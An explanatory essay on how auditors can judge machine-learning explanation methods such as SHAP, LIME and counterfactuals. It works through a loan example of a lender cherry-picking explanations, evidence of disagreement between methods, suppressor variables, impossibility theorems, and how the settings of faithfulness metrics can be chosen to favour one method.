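# Judging explanation methods in model audits: soundness, conformance and selective reporting

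## What does an audit of an explanation have to judge?

Organisations use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a hospital treatment. Many of these models are too complex for a person to understand, so researchers in explainable AI have built tools that produce a short account of why a model gave a particular output. In an audit of explanations, someone outside the organisation that issued these accounts checks them. This is difficult because one decision usually has several explanations, all of which can be true.

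*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional lender, Bob, who uses a model whose only inputs are income, gender and years worked. The model rejects Alice, and she asks for an explanation, as European data-protection law allows. Bob replies that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. This is true, and Alice succeeds when she applies again two years later, after a raise. But Bob also knows, and does not tell her, that the model would have accepted a man with exactly her original income and years of work. An auditor who made either change to Alice's application and reran the model would see an approval, so checking that Bob's explanation is true does not reveal that he withheld the other one.

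*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) calls the party that issues explanations the explanation provider and the person who asks for one the explanation recipient. They might be a bank and a loan applicant, or a hiring agency and a job applicant. Here, the provider also runs the model. The auditor checks the explanations from outside, and may be a regulator, a hired examiner, or a group of recipients who pool the explanations they received. Provider and recipient sometimes want the same thing, as when a company's own data scientists debug its model, and then a wide choice of explanations helps both. When a bank refuses a loan, the provider's and recipient's interests differ, and the provider chooses which explanation to give.

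### Three kinds of explanation

Both statements about Alice are counterfactual explanations, which name changes to the input that would have changed the model's decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed this form for automated decisions, and part of its appeal is that the provider need not disclose the model. A counterfactual found by an algorithm is always correct in the sense that making the changes flips the decision, but it may still be useless. For example, "wait 200 years" could be a correct answer to a refused applicant.

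A feature attribution gives every input feature a score that should express how much it mattered to the output. The best-known method, SHAP (short for Shapley additive explanations), borrows its scores from game theory. SHAP first needs to know what the model would do without a feature. Since most models cannot run with a blank field, SHAP fills the gap with values from other people's records, the background data, and averages the model's outputs. For an applicant $x$ and a set $S$ of features that keep their real values, call that average $v_x(S)$. With $d$ features in all, the score of feature $i$ is

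$$\phi_i(x)=\sum_{S\subseteq [d]\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v_x(S\cup\{i\})-v_x(S)\bigr),$$

where $[d]$ stands for the whole list of features. In words, it is the change that feature $i$ makes when it joins the known features, averaged over every order in which they could join.

Suppose a model uses two features, income and years worked, to predict an applicant's chance of approval. The prediction is 0.60 for the average background applicant, 0.40 given only this applicant's income, 0.50 given only their years worked, and 0.20 given both. Income lowers the prediction by 0.20 if it is added first and by 0.30 if it is added after years worked, so its score is the average, −0.25. Years worked gets −0.15 in the same way. The two scores add up to the whole drop from 0.60 to 0.20. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so practical versions of SHAP work from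 samples.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is the other attribution method common in this literature. It makes many altered copies of the application, collects the model's output for each, fits a simple model, often a linear one, to the results, and uses the coefficients as scores. For Alice, LIME might estimate how much an extra €1,000 of income raises the model's output among applications like hers. A LIME score is therefore a slope, unlike a SHAP score, which is a share of the gap between this applicant and the average one.

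A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one and shown in its place. Bob could publish a small decision tree that refuses anyone who earns under €30,000 and anyone else who has worked less than two years. Builders of surrogates judge them by fidelity, which is how closely they reproduce the real model's predictions on test data. Fidelity is one version of faithfulness, the agreement between an explanation and the behaviour of the model it describes. If Bob's tree and his model agreed on 95 of 100 test applicants, the tree would score very well on fidelity without mentioning gender.

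### Why one decision has many explanations

Different explanation methods give different answers. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) gave this problem its usual name. It reports interviews with 25 data scientists who worked with attribution methods, 21 of whom had often seen two methods conflict over the same prediction. They were concerned when the methods disagreed on the top features, their order or their direction, but almost none minded differences in the raw numbers, since some methods report slopes and others report shares, which are not comparable. One recalled a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial under one method and against it under another.

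Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures, such as the fraction of top features that two explanations share, and applied them to six attribution methods. The results depended heavily on the kind of data. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. For an image classifier, LIME and a sampling version of SHAP shared about 95% of their top image regions, while two methods that score single pixels produced almost uncorrelated rankings. When they showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, 86% of the responses either used a rule of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or expressed uncertainty about which to choose.

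Newer credit data show a similar pattern. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features for a model of loan risk but ranked them in rather different orders, and LIME's first feature was SHAP's eleventh. A recipient who read only the top feature would learn something quite different from each method. Some divergence is expected because the tools work differently. *XALIGN* (2026) points out that one common variant of SHAP uses the structure of tree-based models, another estimates its scores by sampling, and LIME assumes that a straight line fits well near the applicant.

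Counterfactual explanations leave even more room for choice. Goethals and colleagues ran ten counterfactual algorithms on one refused applicant from an Australian credit data set with fourteen features. One algorithm found no counterfactual, one changed only the applicant's other investments, another changed only the bank-account entry, and a fourth changed all fourteen features, including sex.

In *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) measured how many features a provider could keep out of each explanation, and how many it could get in, by switching between algorithms. They applied ten counterfactual algorithms, SHAP and a method that finds if-then rules to 40 data sets and two types of model, which produced 192,000 explanations. Across the ten counterfactual algorithms, the averages were 99.6% for keeping a feature out and 62 to 63% for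 getting one in.

The 99.6% is less serious than it sounds, because counterfactuals are short by design. The algorithm with the shortest explanations changed only about 15% of the features on average, so it alone left out about 85%. The figure for getting features in also depends on length, because algorithms that change many features at once raise it, and it ranged from about 20% on some data sets to 100% on others. Directly comparing two algorithms that both look for small changes is perhaps more informative. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, 71% of the features in the explanations of one (DiCE) were missing from those of the other (SEDC).

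Brughmans and colleagues also suggest that counterfactual methods disagree more than attribution methods do, citing the complete agreement that Krishna and colleagues found over the top seven features. That agreement is not evidence for this, because the data set, on criminal defendants, has only seven features, so any two methods must agree on the top seven.

Even a single method can give different scores for the same prediction when its settings change. SHAP's scores depend on whose records supply the values for features it leaves out, and LIME's depend on how many altered copies of the input it makes and how far they lie from the original. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) tested how many samples are needed before attributions stabilise. Some models needed up to twelve times as many as others, and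 the default values in a widely used software library were too low for many of the models.

Explanations from sampling methods also vary by chance, because these methods draw random numbers that change with the starting number, or seed. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP on the same trained model and the same refused loan. The first run ranked the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. Another ranked savings, the checking account and credit history highest, although the model was confident of its prediction. On a large credit data set, with one type of neural network and 100 background records, the leading feature differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between runs, which was close to the worst result they found. On two smaller data sets, the same network's usual leading feature stayed first about 96 to 97% of the time.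 In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's scores for the same input varied between 2.5 and 4.6 times as much as SHAP's.

Finally, a different model could have been used. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, review the research on Rashomon sets, which are sets of models that predict about equally well on the same task but may work differently. Such sets exist because data capture only part of the world, and a finite sample leaves several models equally defensible. Müller and colleagues trained up to 100 neural networks per data set, varying only the random starting weights. The networks' predictions were nearly indistinguishable, yet their attributions for the same inputs varied widely. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models that made the same predictions, and in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons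 their SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5. A lender using another model from the set could have refused the same applicant and truthfully given a different main reason.

None of this makes any individual explanation false. Goethals and colleagues note that a complex model generally has no single "true internal reason" for a perfect method to uncover, and *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* recommends giving people several diverse counterfactuals in many situations. The problem arises when a provider reports only one and outsiders cannot see how the provider chose it. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, call the power this gives decision makers unchecked.

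### The explanation specification

To check that power, an auditor needs a description of everything that went into the choice. Hinns and colleagues call this the explanation specification. It consists of the set $F$ of trained models that the provider considers, the set $A$ of explanation methods, and a utility function $u$ that scores each candidate explanation, with higher scores for better ones.

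The models and methods together generate the candidates. If $a_f(x)$ is the explanation that method $a$ produces for model $f$ and applicant $x$, then the admissible explanations for $x$ are

$$E_{F,A}(x)=\{\,a_f(x) : f\in F,\ a\in A\,\}.$$

Each combination of model and method must yield exactly one explanation, so Hinns and colleagues count every random seed as a separate method. In one of their examples, a lender has a single model and runs one counterfactual algorithm with ten seeds. $F$ then has one member, $A$ has ten, and each applicant has at most ten admissible explanations. With a second model, there could be twenty. If a provider leaves the seeds open, $A$ is enormous, even if the paperwork lists a single algorithm. They developed the scheme for counterfactuals, but it fits attributions just as well, since each setting of SHAP, with each draw of background records, is one more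 member of $A$.

The utility function $u$ then ranks the candidates. It often gives two of them the same value, so the specification also needs a tie-break, and $u$ and the tie-break together form the ranking rule. Bob had said that he preferred explanations with fewer changes, so $u$ is minus the number of changed features. The gender explanation scores −1 and the explanation by income and years worked scores −2, so the gender explanation ranks first.

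Reasonable rules can rank the same explanations differently. Hinns and colleagues describe a rejected 25-year-old applicant who earns €25,000 and would succeed at age 70 on the same income, or at age 35 on €65,000. A rule that counts changes favours the first alternative, since only age changes, while a rule that measures overall distance from the real application, with income and age on comparable scales, favours the second.

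All this describes the real specification, which only the provider knows. The auditor sees the provider's stated specification, which may be incomplete or wrong.

### Soundness, conformance and selection

An audit has to judge an explanation's soundness, conformance and selection. Soundness is whether the specification suits the question that the explanation should answer. Conformance is whether the reported explanation agrees with the stated specification. Selection is whether the provider chose the explanation, or the specification itself, in order to mislead. Hinns and colleagues make much the same distinctions, and small changes to Alice's story show why answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

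The soundness of an explanation always depends on the question it should answer, so an auditor cannot judge soundness without first settling that question. Suppose that Bob, before he took his first application, adopted a rule that explanations may mention only things an applicant can change, which excludes gender. He follows the rule honestly, and an auditor who reran his procedure would confirm every letter he sent. Alice's letter tells her about income and years worked. If she wanted to know how to get a loan next time, the procedure gave her a useful answer. If a regulator wants to know whether the model treats women differently, the same procedure is useless, because no explanation it allows will ever mention gender, whatever the model does with it.

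In the story Hinns and colleagues tell, the fault is that Bob did not follow his stated rule, which favours the fewest changes. The rule itself suits the regulator's purpose in Alice's case, since it ranks the gender explanation first. An auditor with access to the model, the methods and the rule could generate both candidates, rank them and see that Bob had sent the lower-ranked one. The mismatch would not by itself establish a motive, since outdated software or an unrecorded seed could also produce it. We know Bob's motive from the story, and Hinns and colleagues call what he did cherry-picking because he reported an explanation that was not top-ranked under the rule in force.

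Suppose Bob is more careful. He generates both explanations for Alice, dislikes the one about gender, and only then writes down the rule that explanations may mention only things an applicant can change. He sends Alice her letter and files the rule. The explanation conforms perfectly to the rule, which may be a good one for many purposes, and plenty of lenders might have adopted it in advance. But Bob has not disclosed that he started with a different rule and dropped it when he saw the result. Hinns and colleagues call this omittance. The term also covers runs and methods that a provider tried and did not disclose, such as when it tries fifty seeds and states only the one whose output it liked.

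The careful Bob and the honest Bob give the auditor identical files: the same model, the same rule and the same letter to Alice. Rerunning the procedure gives the same output in both cases, which shows only that the letter could have come from the stated procedure. The two Bobs differ in the order of events, so the auditor can tell them apart only with evidence of that order, such as a copy of the rule that Bob gave to someone else before Alice applied.

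## When does an explanation method answer the auditor's question?

The honest Bob's procedure helped Alice but was useless to a regulator, because the two wanted to know different things. To judge whether a specification is sound, an auditor therefore has to know which questions its explanation methods can answer. Developers seldom say which questions their methods answer, and in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue that this is the field's main fault. A developer designs an algorithm, applies it to a few data sets and offers its output as the explanation. The original LIME paper, for example, does not define which features should be highlighted, so whatever LIME highlights counts as important and no test could show that it is wrong.

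Haufe and colleagues want developers to ask the people who will use the explanations what they need to know, and to write that need down as a formal problem, before designing a method. Developers would then check the method both by proof and on data where the right answer is known. Different users would end up with different problems. In hiring, for example, one explanation is unlikely to serve both a regulator who asks whether sex unduly affects the decisions and a developer who wants to find and drop the inputs that the model ignores.

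### Features that help without being informative

People often read a high attribution as a sign that the feature has something to do with the target, the real-world quantity that the model tries to predict, such as whether a borrower repays. Haufe and colleagues turn this reading into a formal criterion. A method has the statistical association property if a score other than zero always means that the feature and the target are statistically associated. With $e_j$ for the score of feature $x_j$, and $y$ for the target,

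$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y,$$

where $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of".

Most popular methods lack this property, and a two-feature problem called Example A shows why. The target $Z$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first feature is the target plus noise, $X_1 = Z + H_1$, and the second is noise alone, $X_2 = H_2$. The two noises have mean zero, variances of 0.8 and 0.5, and a correlation of 0.8. By itself, $X_2$ carries no information about the target, but it does carry information about the noise in $X_1$ because the two noises are correlated. The best estimate of $H_1$ from $H_2$ is about $1.01\,H_2$, since $0.8\sqrt{0.8/0.5}\approx 1.01$. The best linear model therefore subtracts this estimate and predicts the target from the sign of $X_1 - 1.01\,X_2$. Scaled so that their squares add up to one, the weights are about 0.70 for $X_1$ and −0.71 for $X_2$.

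The subtraction cuts the variance of the noise from 0.8 to about 0.29 and raises accuracy from about 87% to 97%. But it also gives the feature that has nothing to do with the target a slightly larger weight, in absolute value, than the other feature, and attribution scores reflect this. For a linear model whose inputs average zero, SHAP multiplies each weight by the feature's value, so an input with $X_1 = X_2 = 1$ gets scores of 0.70 and −0.71.

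Statisticians call features like $X_2$, which improve a prediction without being predictive themselves, suppressor variables. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but equally common at all ages. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses the patient's age to interpret the reading, and an attribution method will then credit age. Haufe and colleagues list LIME, SHAP, counterfactual explanations and several methods based on gradients (the slopes of the model's output) among those that credit suppressors, although for Shapley values the result can depend on how the method fills in missing features. Using a simpler model does not help. The model in Example A is a linear equation with only two weights, and a reader who took −0.71 as evidence about the target would still be wrong.

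The sign of a score can also mislead. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) imagine a test for diabetes in patients who ate breakfast against their doctor's instructions. Blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus some noise. A reading of 125 is typical both of a healthy patient who ate 100 grams and of a diabetic patient who ate nothing. For a given reading, a model that also receives the amount of carbohydrate eaten will correctly predict a lower probability of diabetes the more the patient ate, and the Shapley values for carbohydrates come out negative. Someone who took these values at face value would conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

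### What predicts the target and what moves the output

A good defense of the attribution methods is that the model's output in Example A does depend on $X_2$. If we change only that input, the output moves slightly more than it would for the same change in $X_1$. The score of −0.71 is therefore correct as a description of what moves the output, even though it is wrong about what predicts the target. Auditors often want to know what moves the output, since they are examining a model rather than the world.

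But this question is also ambiguous when features are linked. In Haufe and colleagues' Example B, $X_1 = Y - X_2$, where the target $Y$ is independent of $X_2$, and the best model adds the two features to recover $Y$ exactly. They state that intervening on $X_2$ would not affect the model's output. This is true if $X_1$ responds as it would in the world, because raising $X_2$ by one then lowers $X_1$ by one and leaves the sum unchanged. But if an auditor edits only the field for $X_2$, raising it by one, the output also rises by one.

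In a discrimination audit, whether a model uses sex can depend on which applicants the auditor compares. Suppose men score five points higher on an aptitude test than women who would do the job equally well, and a hiring model corrects for this by subtracting five points from men's scores. A woman and a man who both scored 80 get predictions of 80 and 75, so editing the field for sex changes the output. But a woman and a man who would do the job equally well get the same prediction. Haufe and colleagues warn that high importance on a protected attribute does not necessarily mean that the model uses it to predict, because the model may only be removing its influence from other inputs. A regulator who compares applicants with equal test scores would reply that this model clearly uses sex. No attribution score can settle which comparison is right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026)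 adds that most attributions measure association relative to chosen reference data, and amount to causal effects only under assumptions that users rarely state.

The statistical association property is also too strict for some purposes. A method called Pattern satisfies it by relating each feature to the model's output separately, and in Example A this correctly gives $X_2$ no importance. But Martin and Haufe concede that this approach misses information that exists only in combinations of features. For instance, suppose the target is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Neither coin alone gives any information about the target, but together they determine it. A method with the property must give both coins a score of zero. This counts against Haufe and colleagues' claim that the property is necessary for all the usual purposes of explanation, since one purpose they list is discovering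 diseases that depend on an interaction between several genes.

Martin and Haufe propose a version of Shapley values that keeps the combinations. It treats the other features as if someone had set them by hand instead of observing them. If someone sets the glucose value to 125, breakfast no longer helps to explain it, and carbohydrates get a score of zero. Calculating such scores requires a causal diagram, which observational data alone generally cannot supply.

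### What an attribution reveals about nearby behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that even an auditor who cares only about the model cannot safely rely on SHAP for a large and common class of questions about what the model does when a feature changes somewhat. Such questions include whether a higher income would raise a particular applicant's chances and whether the output responds to a watermark on an X-ray.

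Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the gap between the output for this input and the average output over the background data:

$$\sum_{j}\phi_j(x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\,[f(X)].$$

An explanation method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions that each use a single feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference input to the real one.

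Suppose two models use only income, and both give an applicant a 0.40 chance of approval and average 0.60 over the background applicants. Because SHAP is complete, income scores −0.20 in both. But at a slightly higher income, one model's output may rise and the other's may fall. Whatever a model does near this applicant, its outputs at quite different incomes can still bring the average to 0.60. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, because when a model ignores every feature but one, that feature must get the score it would get alone.

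Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result as a limit on a statistical test. The auditor sees only the attribution for one input and has to decide between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with income near this applicant or that it falls. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the least favourable model. Then, for any rule the auditor might use,

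$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss that ignores the attribution gives 0.5 for both, so no rule offers a better guaranteed trade-off than guessing.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the background data must contain values of the feature outside the neighbourhood the auditor asks about, though a single such record can be enough. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to include models that show the behaviour in question near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks meet this second condition, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods recover a linear model's behaviour correctly.

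This worst-case result does not show that SHAP misleads about any particular trained network, and it does not apply to an auditor who has other evidence about the model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, five tabular and three of images. They varied single features by up to 10% of their range and recorded whether the output was higher when the feature was above or below its original value, and whether the feature changed the output unusually strongly. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted both at close to chance in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but every method was close to chance on images.

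Part of this is expected, since SHAP scores are not slopes and their signs need not match the slope at the applicant's own income. The results are therefore evidence against a way of reading SHAP scores, not against how they are calculated. People do read them this way. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's survival results.

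An auditor who can run the model can more simply change the feature and see whether the output changes. For very small changes, the gradient gives the answer. For larger ones, the auditor can try many values, and if there is a limit on how fast the output can change, a fixed number of random queries limits the chance of missing a change of a given size. Suppose that the chance of approval can change by at most 0.01 per €1,000 of income, and the auditor wants to know whether any raise of up to €20,000 would change it by 0.05. At that rate, a change of 0.05 takes at least €5,000 to build up. If such a raise exists, the output therefore differs from its original value over at least €5,000 of the range, and a randomly chosen income reveals a change with a probability of at least one in four. Ten random queries would all miss it less than 6% of the time. There are no false alarms, because any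 change in the output proves that it depends on income.

The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features tested at once. In one of Bilodeau and colleagues' examples, with ten features, it takes roughly 20,000 evaluations to detect a 1% change in the output more than 90% of the time. Someone also has to justify the assumption that there is a limit on how fast the model's output can change. Models built from decision trees have no such limit, because their output changes in jumps.

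### Judging an explanation by the decision it improves

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) start from the decision that the reader of an explanation has to make. The evaluator writes down the possible states of the world, the available actions and a utility for each combination. The value of an explanation is the improvement in expected utility that it brings. In one example, a doctor must decide whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds the disease has a utility of 1, a needless biopsy 0, and no biopsy 0.5.

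Before testing anyone, the evaluator can calculate the most that there is to gain. Imagine an ideal decision maker who knows every probability that links the evidence $v$ to the true state $s$. The best average result this person can reach is

$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,u(a,s)\mid v\,]\Bigr],$$

where $a$ is the chosen action and $u$ the utility. The evaluator compares this with the best result that someone could reach without seeing any evidence. In data from hospital patients with chest X-rays, the difference was about 0.12, or roughly a quarter of the result without evidence. If the difference were close to zero, there would be little reason to expect any explanation to help.

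Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal decision maker gains nothing from the explanation. The explanation is a function of the input and the prediction, so it adds no information for someone who already has both and can use them perfectly. Explanations help people because people cannot use the input and prediction perfectly. The proof treats the model as fixed, but an auditor often does not know the model. A SHAP score could then inform even an ideal auditor, because it depends on the model's outputs for inputs that the auditor has not seen.

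Experiments are needed to measure how much real people gain from explanations. Guo and colleagues reanalysed one in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. A heatmap of the words that mattered to the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 13. Showing similar reviews as examples raised it by 8 points. A heatmap that highlighted random words, which served as a placebo, raised it by 7 points, with an interval from 3 to 10. Because the placebo produced most of the benefit, the gain in accuracy is poor evidence that the real heatmap told people much about the model. An auditor who uses this kind of test should ask for a placebo too.

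In a second experiment, on the sentiment of book and beer reviews, four types of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. The calculation would have predicted this, since the explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own judgements lacked. Guo and colleagues also tried a task closer to an audit, in which judges saw short descriptions of patterns active inside a language model and had to tell whether it had learned from toxic comments. One description did not improve accuracy, and five improved it by 4 points. Another language model stood in for the human judges, so this is weak evidence about what auditors would gain.

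The approach requires specifying whose decision counts, since Bob's letter has some value for Alice's next application but none for a regulator deciding whether to investigate Bob. When people agree on the decision but not on the utility function, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the value under a family of utility functions and reporting the lowest.

### Explanations with proofs

If a model can be written as a logical formula, an explanation of it can come with a proof. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, work with two kinds of explanation. A "why" explanation is a set $S$ of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take:

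$$\forall z\in\mathcal{Z}:\ \Bigl(\bigwedge_{i\in S} z_i=x_i\Bigr)\rightarrow f(z)=f(x).$$

Here $x$ is the applicant, $f$ is the model and $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of all inputs that count as possible. A "why not" explanation is a set $T$ of features such that changing only those features can alter the decision:

$$\exists z\in\mathcal{Z}:\ \Bigl(\bigwedge_{i\notin T} z_i=x_i\Bigr)\wedge f(z)\neq f(x).$$

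Both sets must be minimal, meaning no feature can be dropped from either. In Alice's case, gender alone is a "why not" explanation, so a solver that lists all such explanations will find it.

The guarantee covers only the inputs in $\mathcal{Z}$, so someone must decide which inputs are possible. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a small model that predicts who has a high income. It predicts a low income for men whose marital status is not "married" and whose family relationship is not "husband", and a high income for everyone else. A separated man who does not live in a family therefore gets a low prediction. If every combination of values is possible, the "why" explanation for this prediction needs his marital status, family relationship and sex. Marital status alone is a "why not" explanation, because changing it to "married" gives a high prediction.

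Now suppose we add the rule that men who do not live in a family are always separated. His sex and family relationship then guarantee the low prediction, so the "why" explanation shrinks to those two features. Marital status alone is no longer a "why not" explanation, because the rule excludes a married man who does not live in a family. The model and the man are the same, and each explanation is provably correct for its own set of inputs. The rule holds in the six-row sample that Yu and colleagues use for illustration, but it is false in general, since many men who live outside a family have never married.

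For real data, they extract such rules automatically and keep only those without exceptions in the training records. On records held back for testing, the rules were right more than 99% of the time on average. With these rules, the shortest "why" explanations for a rule-based model of census incomes shrank from an average of 7.46 features to 3.65, while the shortest "why not" explanations grew from 1.00 to 1.60.

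Yu and colleagues then applied the same standard to SHAP, checking whether the features it scored in favour of a decision were enough to guarantee that decision. With rule-based models, SHAP's explanations passed 49% of the time when every combination of inputs was possible, and 92% of the time when the extracted rules excluded some. LIME's pass rate rose from 6% to 31%. The attributions were the same in both tests and only the set of possible inputs changed, so an auditor should treat that set as part of the explanation specification. Yu and colleagues also provide an algorithm that lists the rules each explanation relies on, so that a person can reject a false rule.

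Proofs of this kind are limited mainly by the type of model. Yu and colleagues used lists of rules, collections of small decision trees and a simplified type of neural network, after sorting numerical features into four to six intervals. An auditor of a large image classifier will probably not get such a proof.

### The settings of evaluation metrics

Providers who cannot offer proofs often defend a method with a faithfulness score. For an image classifier, the usual test overwrites pixels in groups, from most to least important according to the explanation, and records the model's output after each step. If the explanation has found the pixels that matter, the output should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the output curve is better. Haufe and colleagues object that this test rewards methods for crediting suppressors, since scrambling $X_2$ in Example A makes the model less accurate.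 This is a serious fault if the test is meant to show what predicts the target, but not if it is meant to show what changes the model's output.

Whatever the auditor's question, someone must choose what to overwrite the pixels with. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, compared three attribution methods on a network that recognises handwritten digits, with lower scores being better. Saliency uses plain gradients, Kernel SHAP is a sampling version of SHAP, and layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the network's layers.

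| Method | Pixels replaced with noise | Pixels blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation is the worst of the three methods when pixels are overwritten with noise and the best when they are blurred. Researchers commonly use both settings, and they have no known correct explanation to check the results against. Overwriting with black is also common, but it may change almost nothing on images with a black background. An image with many overwritten pixels also looks unlike the training data, so the output may fall for that reason and not because an important pixel is gone. Researchers also choose how many pixels to overwrite at each step and whether to rescale the attributions first. Wickstrøm and colleagues found that someone free to choose among the accepted settings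 can often change which method comes out best.

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, found a similar reversal in models that detect defects on semiconductor wafers. When they set overwritten pixels to zero, one type of network and its explanation method scored 0.211, against 0.432 to 0.525 for three others (lower is again better). The order reversed when they used blurring instead. They conclude that a faithfulness score is specific to a combination of model, explanation method and way of overwriting, and that an audit should report all three.

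Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every accepted setting and averaging the ranks. This leaves less room for picking a convenient setting, but the result still depends on which settings are accepted. Averaged over only the two columns in the table, saliency comes first, with one first place and one second. Over all 18 accepted combinations of settings for the digits, saliency came last and layer-wise relevance propagation came first. Ranks also depend on which other methods are compared, and calculating them takes a lot of computation. Across all four data sets, layer-wise relevance propagation and Kernel SHAP had average scores of 0.29 and 0.31, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.31, so the procedure did not clearly separate them.

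Evaluators can avoid overwriting by building data in which they know the right answer. Haufe and colleagues describe one such benchmark, which adds artificial lesions to brain scans so that the evaluator knows which pixels are informative. Controlled tests can uncover faults that a plausible-looking heatmap would hide. *Feature salience* (2026) found that attributions for image models depended mainly on visual properties unrelated to the target. But the right answers in such a benchmark also depend on the question being asked. If the benchmark marks only features associated with the target as correct, it will count highlighting a suppressor as an error, even when the auditor is asking what moves the output and so needs to see the suppressor.

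## What makes a rule for ranking counterfactual explanations sound?

When a refused application has several valid counterfactual explanations, the ranking rule determines which one the applicant receives. An auditor checking whether the specification is sound therefore has to examine this rule as well as the methods that produce the explanations.

### The usual criteria

*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) reviews what developers want from a counterfactual explanation. The basic requirement is validity, which means that the changes alter the decision. Four other criteria are commonly used to rank the valid candidates. Sparsity means that few features change, and proximity means that the total change is small. Plausibility means that the altered applicant resembles people in the data, so a 22-year-old with 15 years of work would score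 poorly. Actionability excludes changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger.

Sparsity and proximity have simple formulas. For an applicant $x$ and an altered applicant $e$ with $d$ features, the two utilities are

$$u_{\text{sparse}}(x,e)=-\sum_{j=1}^{d}\mathbf{1}[x_j\neq e_j],\qquad u_{\text{prox}}(x,e)=-\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d}\Bigl(\frac{x_j-e_j}{r_j}\Bigr)^2}.$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[x_j\neq e_j]$ is 1 if feature $j$ changed and 0 otherwise. The scale $r_j$ makes changes in euros and years comparable, and is often the range of the feature in the data. With that scale, a switch in a two-valued feature, such as from a temporary to a permanent job, counts as 1.

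Requiring plausibility guards against a known weakness of proximity, which is that the closest counterfactual may be unrealistic. Changes that people can barely see are often enough to change an image classifier's answer, apparently because the altered image lies slightly outside the space of real images. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* concludes that an explanation should come from a possible world, and that this matters at least as much as closeness.

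The criteria often conflict. Stefanowski finds no clear guidelines for choosing among them beyond checking validity. He also notes that studies of new algorithms generally show improvement on selected criteria.

### Five candidates under two rules

In an example from Hinns and colleagues, whether gender appears in the explanation depends on the choice between sparsity and proximity. A model rejects a loan application from a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job, and the specified methods find five valid counterfactuals.

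| | Income | Gender | Employment | Age | Features changed | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | €25,000 | F | temporary | 30 | | |
| $e_1$ | €28,000 | M | temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| $e_2$ | €30,000 | F | permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| $e_3$ | €26,000 | F | permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| $e_4$ | €35,000 | M | temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| $e_5$ | €30,000 | M | permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

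The scales are the ranges in the table, €10,000 for income and five years for age. Candidate $e_1$ changes income by 0.3 of its range and switches gender, which gives a distance of $\sqrt{0.3^2+1^2}\approx 1.044$. Candidate $e_3$ changes income by 0.1 of its range, changes age by 0.2 of its range and switches employment, which gives $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.2^2+1^2}\approx 1.025$.

Under the sparsity rule, the lender would tell the applicant that a man who earned €3,000 more would have got the loan. Under the proximity rule, it would tell her that she needed to have a permanent job, earn €1,000 more and be a year older. A regulator looking for discrimination would learn something important from $e_1$ but nothing from $e_3$.

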